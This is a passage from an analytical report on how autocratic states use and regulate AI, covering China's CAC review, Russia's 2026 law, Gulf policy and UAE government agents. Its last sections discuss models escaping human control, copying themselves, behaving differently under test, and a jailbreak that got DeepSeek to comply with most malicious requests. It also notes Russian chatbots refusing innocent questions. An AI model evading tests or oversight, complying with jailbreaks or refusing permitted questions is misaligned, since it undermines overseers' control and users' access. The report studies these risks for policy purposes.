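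Wang applies this to the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and finds the strongest response in the United States, which sees China as a serious rival. Brazil, which has no comparable rival, responded later, and critics said its first full strategy lacked the means to carry it out. The comparison is useful, but it measures capacity mainly by policies, spending and new institutions, which don't show that a government has become better at getting things done. Wang also chose all four countries because they had increased their efforts, so the study can't show what would have happened without competition over AI.

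Tilly's mechanism may not work in oil states either, because Abu Dhabi can pay for data centres without building a tax administration. It may still need better records and more skilled officials if it wants to use AI throughout the government.

### AI agents in government offices

Agents make the case for replacing officials more plausible, because they can read applications, search records, draft decisions and pass cases on, which is much of what a bureaucracy does. Routine work also avoids the problem of rare events. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit and 100,000 of them are ineligible. A system that is 99% accurate in both directions would correctly reject 99,000 people and wrongly reject 9,000, so about 92% of its rejections would be right. The same accuracy was almost useless for finding ten dissidents. But someone would still need to hear appeals from the 9,000 people wrongly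 rejected, and 1,000 ineligible people would receive the benefit.

The UAE has the most ambitious plan, which is to move half of its government's sectors, services and processes to agentic AI within two years. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August to launch the strategic part of the project. In *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026), Faisal describes FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents inside secure government systems. Its first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud.

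Dubai's own programme will assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026).

The plan depends on the UAE's existing officials. In *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, Ata reports that the government intends to train more than 80,000 employees to use agents. A shared platform also requires ministries to agree on data formats, access rules and who is responsible for mistakes. The UAE already had a strong administration, so even complete success wouldn't show that a weak state could do the same.

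There is little evidence yet of what these agents have achieved. "Half of government" could mean half of all services, half of all cases or half of officials' working time. A ministry could also meet the target by adding an agent to simple services that few people use. Better measures would include how many cases agents finish without help, how often their decisions are wrong and how quickly people can get errors corrected.

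China has taken a more decentralised route. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models, for tasks such as checking documents and directing residents' requests to the right office. The district, which had reason to impress its superiors, said that the systems corrected the format of documents with more than 95% accuracy and cut checking time by 90%. Futian is also one of China's richest urban districts, with good digital records and many technology companies nearby, so its results are weak evidence of how well such systems would work in a poor rural county.

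In October 2025 China's central government issued guidelines for using large AI models in public administration. The guidelines describe the models as assistants to officials, warn about invented answers and tell county governments to generally rely on computing resources from higher levels of government. The last instruction could keep local governments from building more data centres that sit idle, as they did under earlier plans. It also suggests that Beijing doesn't expect AI to remove the need for supervision.

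AI agents may eventually change state capacity more than facial recognition did. A poor state that can't train or pay enough tax inspectors might use agents to read company accounts, so that each inspector could handle many more cases. The government would still need companies to file accounts, courts to enforce its demands and rulers willing to tax their friends. Agents could substitute for part of a bureaucracy where skilled labour is the main shortage, but better models will help much less where records are missing or powerful people ignore the rules.

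## Regulating AI companies and frontier models

A government that runs its offices on AI depends on the companies that provide it, so it needs a way to make them obey. It has to give orders, inspect the companies, detect any breaches and get them corrected. Despotic power is enough to give orders, but the other steps require infrastructural power.

Fear can replace some of the inspection. Suppose a company would gain $G$ from breaking a rule and lose $F$ if officials caught it, which happens with probability $q$. It has a financial reason to comply only if

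$$qF > G$$

If a company gains 100 million yuan from breaking a rule and the fine is 1 billion, officials need to catch more than 10% of breaches to deter it. If the owner would lose a company worth 50 billion yuan, catching just over 0.2% is enough. An autocrat who can ruin an owner therefore needs far fewer inspectors than a regulator whose fines have a legal limit.

But threats can't make a developer fix a dangerous ability it hasn't noticed. Heavy penalties also give staff a reason to hide accidents.

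### China's rules, step by step

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. It has written rules for one kind of service at a time.

| Rule | In force | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | March 2022 | Describe influential algorithms to the CAC within ten working days of launch |
| Pre-release review | August 2023 | Test generative AI services and file them before offering them to the public |
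| Labelling | September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden data |
| General AI law and life-cycle standards | Announced November 2026 | Not yet settled |

The registry covers algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, such as those that choose which videos a user sees. Companies file after launch, so officials can use the registry to see which algorithms are running but not to prevent their launch.

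The review of generative AI works more like licensing. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including undermining national unity, discrimination and copyright infringement. A company has to sample at least 1,000 of its model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The company submits its results to a local office of the CAC, and officials run their own tests.

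The labelling rules also give social media platforms some of the work. AI services must put a visible label on realistic images, audio and video, and record in the file's metadata that AI made them. Platforms check the metadata and warn users when a post is or may be AI-generated. A screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, so determined forgers can evade the system more easily than careless users.

### Enforcement by the CAC

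China's pre-release review has made companies delay and change their products. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after officials cleared it. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others. An employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation, then spent months guessing what to change. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had held up an AI service that Apple and Alibaba wanted to launch on iPhones in China.

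Companies can also act quickly. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, Chinese companies switched off image recognition in several chatbots so that students couldn't use them to answer photographed questions. It isn't clear whether officials ordered this or the companies volunteered.

Staffing is harder to judge because the CAC doesn't publish how many people it has examining models. It had cleared 346 generative AI services by March 2025, or about 18 a month. This load is manageable partly because companies do most of the testing themselves.

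Smaller products get less attention before release. In the first phase of the CAC's 2025 campaign against AI misuse, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products. They can evidently correct breaches on a large scale, but thousands of products had reached users before anyone stopped them.

### Growth and the promised AI law

The Chinese government has repeatedly softened its rules to help the industry. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and retrain a faulty model within three months. The final version dropped the deadline, required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data, and exempted models that they don't offer to the public. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the plan for 2025.

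The law is back on the agenda. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that the government would speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin reports that he also promised laws on data, compute, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules covering a system's whole life cycle. The current review begins only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. Life-cycle standards could also cover training and a company's private use of a model, which could matter a great deal for frontier models.

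Security officials seem to want faster progress. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But the agency that announced the legislation also promotes the industry. At the same press conference, its officials promised to deepen AI Plus and spread AI across more industries, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). How strict the law is will probably depend on which agency enforces it.

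### Russia's 2026 law

Russia's first AI law was initially planned around inspection but became mainly a plan for state support. A draft open for consultation until April 2026 would have required operators to test their systems for illegal uses and federal security bodies to check "trusted" models (Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*). The state oil company Rosneft objected that building AI in isolation from the rest of the world was technically unworkable, UNITED24 Media reports.

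By June officials had rewritten the bill. Meduza (2026) reported that they had dropped the "trusted" category, intended for government systems and critical infrastructure. The new text had only 13 articles and postponed the question of liability, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

Vladimir Putin signed the law on 26 July. It covers models with at least a billion parameters, including some small enough to run on a phone. Developers can apply for one of two official statuses. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible, while a "national" model may include foreign open-licence components. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", according to the Atlantic Council.

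To check reproducibility, officials would have to repeat an expensive training run or have enough expertise to judge the developer's records. The values check is much easier, because anyone can ask a chatbot about the war in Ukraine.

According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the authorities have not yet set any penalties for violating the law, so $F$ in the deterrence model is unknown. The government may reserve some sectors for approved models, but models already in use there by March 2027 could remain until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law ignores security and protects the dominance of Sberbank and Yandex.

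The Russian state can still shape the output of domestic models. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI both refuse to answer even innocent questions about Putin, and did so before the developers' main duties under the law took effect. Ownership and the need for official favour seem to have been enough to produce these refusals. According to Pozychanyuk's *Russia's place in the AI race*, the bill's message is that developers must work with the state if they want to prosper.

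### Lighter rules in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia regulate AI through data protection laws, media rules and voluntary principles. The UAE published a charter of 12 AI principles in 2024, and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority has issued guidelines on ethics and generative AI. These documents describe good practice but give officials little power to stop a model.

Light rules suit countries that want foreign companies to build data centres. A draft law that Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published in April 2025 would let some data centres operate under the law of a foreign customer's country. Saudi Arabia would gain business by giving up part of its authority over what happens inside those data centres.

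Rulers in the Gulf can control local AI companies without much formal regulation because they own or lead them. They can easily give these companies orders, but independent inspection is difficult because few officials would want to tell Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, that one of its systems was unsafe. The most thorough known inspection of G42's chips is for the US government, which checks who uses them but not whether the models are safe.

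### Foreign and open-weight models

A government has the most control over a closed model that a domestic company runs at home.

| Government | Foreign closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| China | Can block access and keep them out of local products | Can review public services built on them, but can't recall copies |
| Russia | Makes access harder, but many people still use them | Can check a local version's answers, but didn't supervise its training |
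| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Can set terms for companies that want to operate there | Can restrict public services, but have few AI-specific rules |

China's rules on generative AI let the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. A 2024 standard also required companies to build public services only on models that had completed the CAC's filing process. This kept most foreign open-weight models out of Chinese products, though programmers can still run them privately.

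Chinese open-weight models are a bigger gap in the system. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all have published weights (Zhou Li, 2026), so the Chinese government can't recall them, though it could stop their developers from publishing the next ones. Users can also undo the models' political training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors.

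Russia's control is weaker. Kremlin official Boris Rapoport said in December 2026 that more than half of Russian AI users rely on foreign models, according to Meduza. The state has made ChatGPT harder to reach without banning it. Even approved Russian products are often built on foreign models. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cites tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that the main Russian models other than GigaChat were based on Alibaba's Qwen. A Russian inspector can test how such a model answers but has no independent record of how Alibaba trained it.

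### Why governments centralise AI rules

Sun and Chen (2025) asked in *Destined for Balance?* why some countries centralise AI governance while others spread it among local governments, companies and researchers. They compared eight countries using fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each country belongs to a category, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Their measure of decentralisation combines national and local AI policies, the role of companies and civil society, and the number of open models, datasets and developer communities.

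| Country | Decentralised governance | Strong AI research | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| United States | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Germany | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| France | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Brazil | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Singapore | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| India | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Russia | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

They found that countries with high incomes and strong AI research tend to decentralise, while those with high incomes and weak research tend to centralise. They also called high income a necessary condition for decentralisation, based on the formula

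$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

where $x_i$ is country $i$'s score for income and $y_i$ its score for decentralisation. The result is 0.96, where 1 would mean that no country is more decentralised than it is rich. But income also scores 0.85 as a necessary condition for centralisation. Seven of the eight countries count as more rich than poor, so high income would look almost necessary for nearly any outcome.

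The link between strong AI research and decentralised governance may partly reflect how Sun and Chen measured governance. Countries with strong AI research naturally publish more open models and datasets, which Sun and Chen count as signs of decentralised governance. The link also weakened when they applied a stricter threshold, under which high income and strong research were sufficient for decentralised governance only in combination with high ethical risk.

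Two countries don't fit the pattern. Singapore has a high income and fairly strong research but centralised governance, which Sun and Chen trace to its tradition of state planning. It has no dedicated AI law and guides companies with voluntary frameworks and testing tools. France has a high income and weaker research, but its score of 0.48 is just below the 0.50 threshold for the centralised group. Sun and Chen attribute this to its effort to involve companies and the public.

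The study also shows why centralisation is a poor measure of control. China ranks as the most decentralised of the eight, probably because its provinces and cities issue many AI policies and its companies publish many models. The central government can still overrule any of them. Russia ranks as the most centralised, but it can't supervise the foreign models many of its citizens use. Sun and Chen treat income as a proxy for infrastructural power, and Singapore, the most capable of the ten autocracies compared earlier, is one of their two exceptions.

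### Rulers and the owners of AI companies

Chinese technology founders learned the limits of their independence from what happened to Jack Ma, who co-founded Alibaba. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which was about to raise around $34 billion. The competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek to a meeting with business leaders.

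After Ma's case, owners have good reason to obey even vague signals. But his offence was public criticism, which anyone could hear, and the government had for years tolerated many of the business practices it later punished. The case therefore shows that officials can discipline a founder, but it is weaker evidence of whether they could find a hidden fault.

Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that AI wealth could change the balance of power inside autocracies. He studies dictators who opened their economies. Established elites, such as party officials and generals, feared that new business owners would dilute their influence, and leaders who needed those elites often reassured them by repressing outsiders. Kaire thinks that if AI companies produce rich people whose success depends on the leader, the leader could rely more on them and less on the old elite.

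For China, Kaire cites the Central Science and Technology Commission, which a close ally of Xi leads, and the state's promotion of companies that follow Xi's priorities. He accepts that nobody knows how far this has gone. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, because Liang built it with hedge fund profits and still has a controlling stake. But Liang depends on official goodwill for nearly everything else, including the freedom to stay in business.

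If Kaire is right, regulation could become less reliable. A company owner who owes everything to the leader will follow orders, but a leader who needs that owner's support may not want to give them. Lower officials may also hesitate to report faults in a favoured company.

Russia's rulers have tighter control over company owners. Gateway House describes state-linked shareholdings in Sberbank, the social network VK and the facial recognition company NTechLab, and forced changes of ownership. Oleg Tinkov, founder of what is now T-Bank, says he had to sell his 35% stake after criticising the invasion of Ukraine. This pressure makes companies obey, but it also drives companies beyond the state's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Nebius and other firms with Russian founders clearly prefer to operate outside Russia.

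### Loss of control as Chinese policy

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark essay about AI. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement.

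jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Chinese developers are certainly not doing so. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

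The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. A summary on Qiushi's website calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. The summary doesn't specify what test result would require a company to stop. Much of the essay concerns international politics, including American export controls, and it recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

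In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. In September 2025 a government standards committee added loss of control to its own national framework.

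These frameworks are voluntary. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together several of the country's leading research bodies and represents China abroad. Neither it nor the government testing institutes in the United States and Britain can order a company to withhold a model. The CAC has that power, which its reviewers have mainly used to check content. The 2024 standard advises companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but none of these dangers is among the 31 risks they must test for.

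### Can an autocracy control autonomous AI?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states govern largely through threats and loyalty, which don't work on an AI agent because it can't go to prison, feel fear or believe in the party. It may also be able to copy itself to another country. If AI also replaces many workers, the regime will have more discontented citizens to manage.

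Veitch's argument about punishment is weaker than it seems, because a state doesn't need to frighten an AI system if it can switch off the computers. Governments with strong infrastructural power are good at finding the large data centers that run these systems. Rulers also have long experience of officials who only pretend to be loyal. The argument is stronger for agents that can run on small or foreign machines, especially if their weights are public. However, Veitch offers little evidence that such agents already threaten any regime, and his argument applies to democracies as well.

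A better reason for doubt is that censoring a model differs from making it safe. Censors know which subjects they care about and can recognise a forbidden answer when they see one. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour may not know what to ask, and the behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of cases, the probability that $n$ independent tests reveal it at least once is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

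If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 answers ($p = 0.0001$), testers who sample 1,000 answers have less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. They need about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. A chatbot with this failure rate that handles a million similar requests a day would misbehave about 100 times daily. Good testers improve their odds by trying to provoke failures, but few people have the expertise to do this. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can't assume that a model behaves the same way in both.

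DeepSeek's models provide some direct evidence that political control over a model's output doesn't carry over to preventing misuse. In September 2025, CAISI found that these models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. But when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI tested downloaded weights, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, but anyone can download those weights, so a criminal would probably use that version.

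Parts of China's regulatory system would help against catastrophic risks. Officials know who offers the main models, have experienced testers in many cities, and can delay a release. They could fairly easily add tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks to the existing review. Extending the review to models that a company uses only internally would be harder, because officials would have to enter laboratories before there is a product to examine.

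Governments would also need developers to report near misses, such as a model trying to copy itself. A company will probably report such an incident if it expects the regulator to help, but it has a strong incentive to delete the logs if it expects officials to replace its founder.
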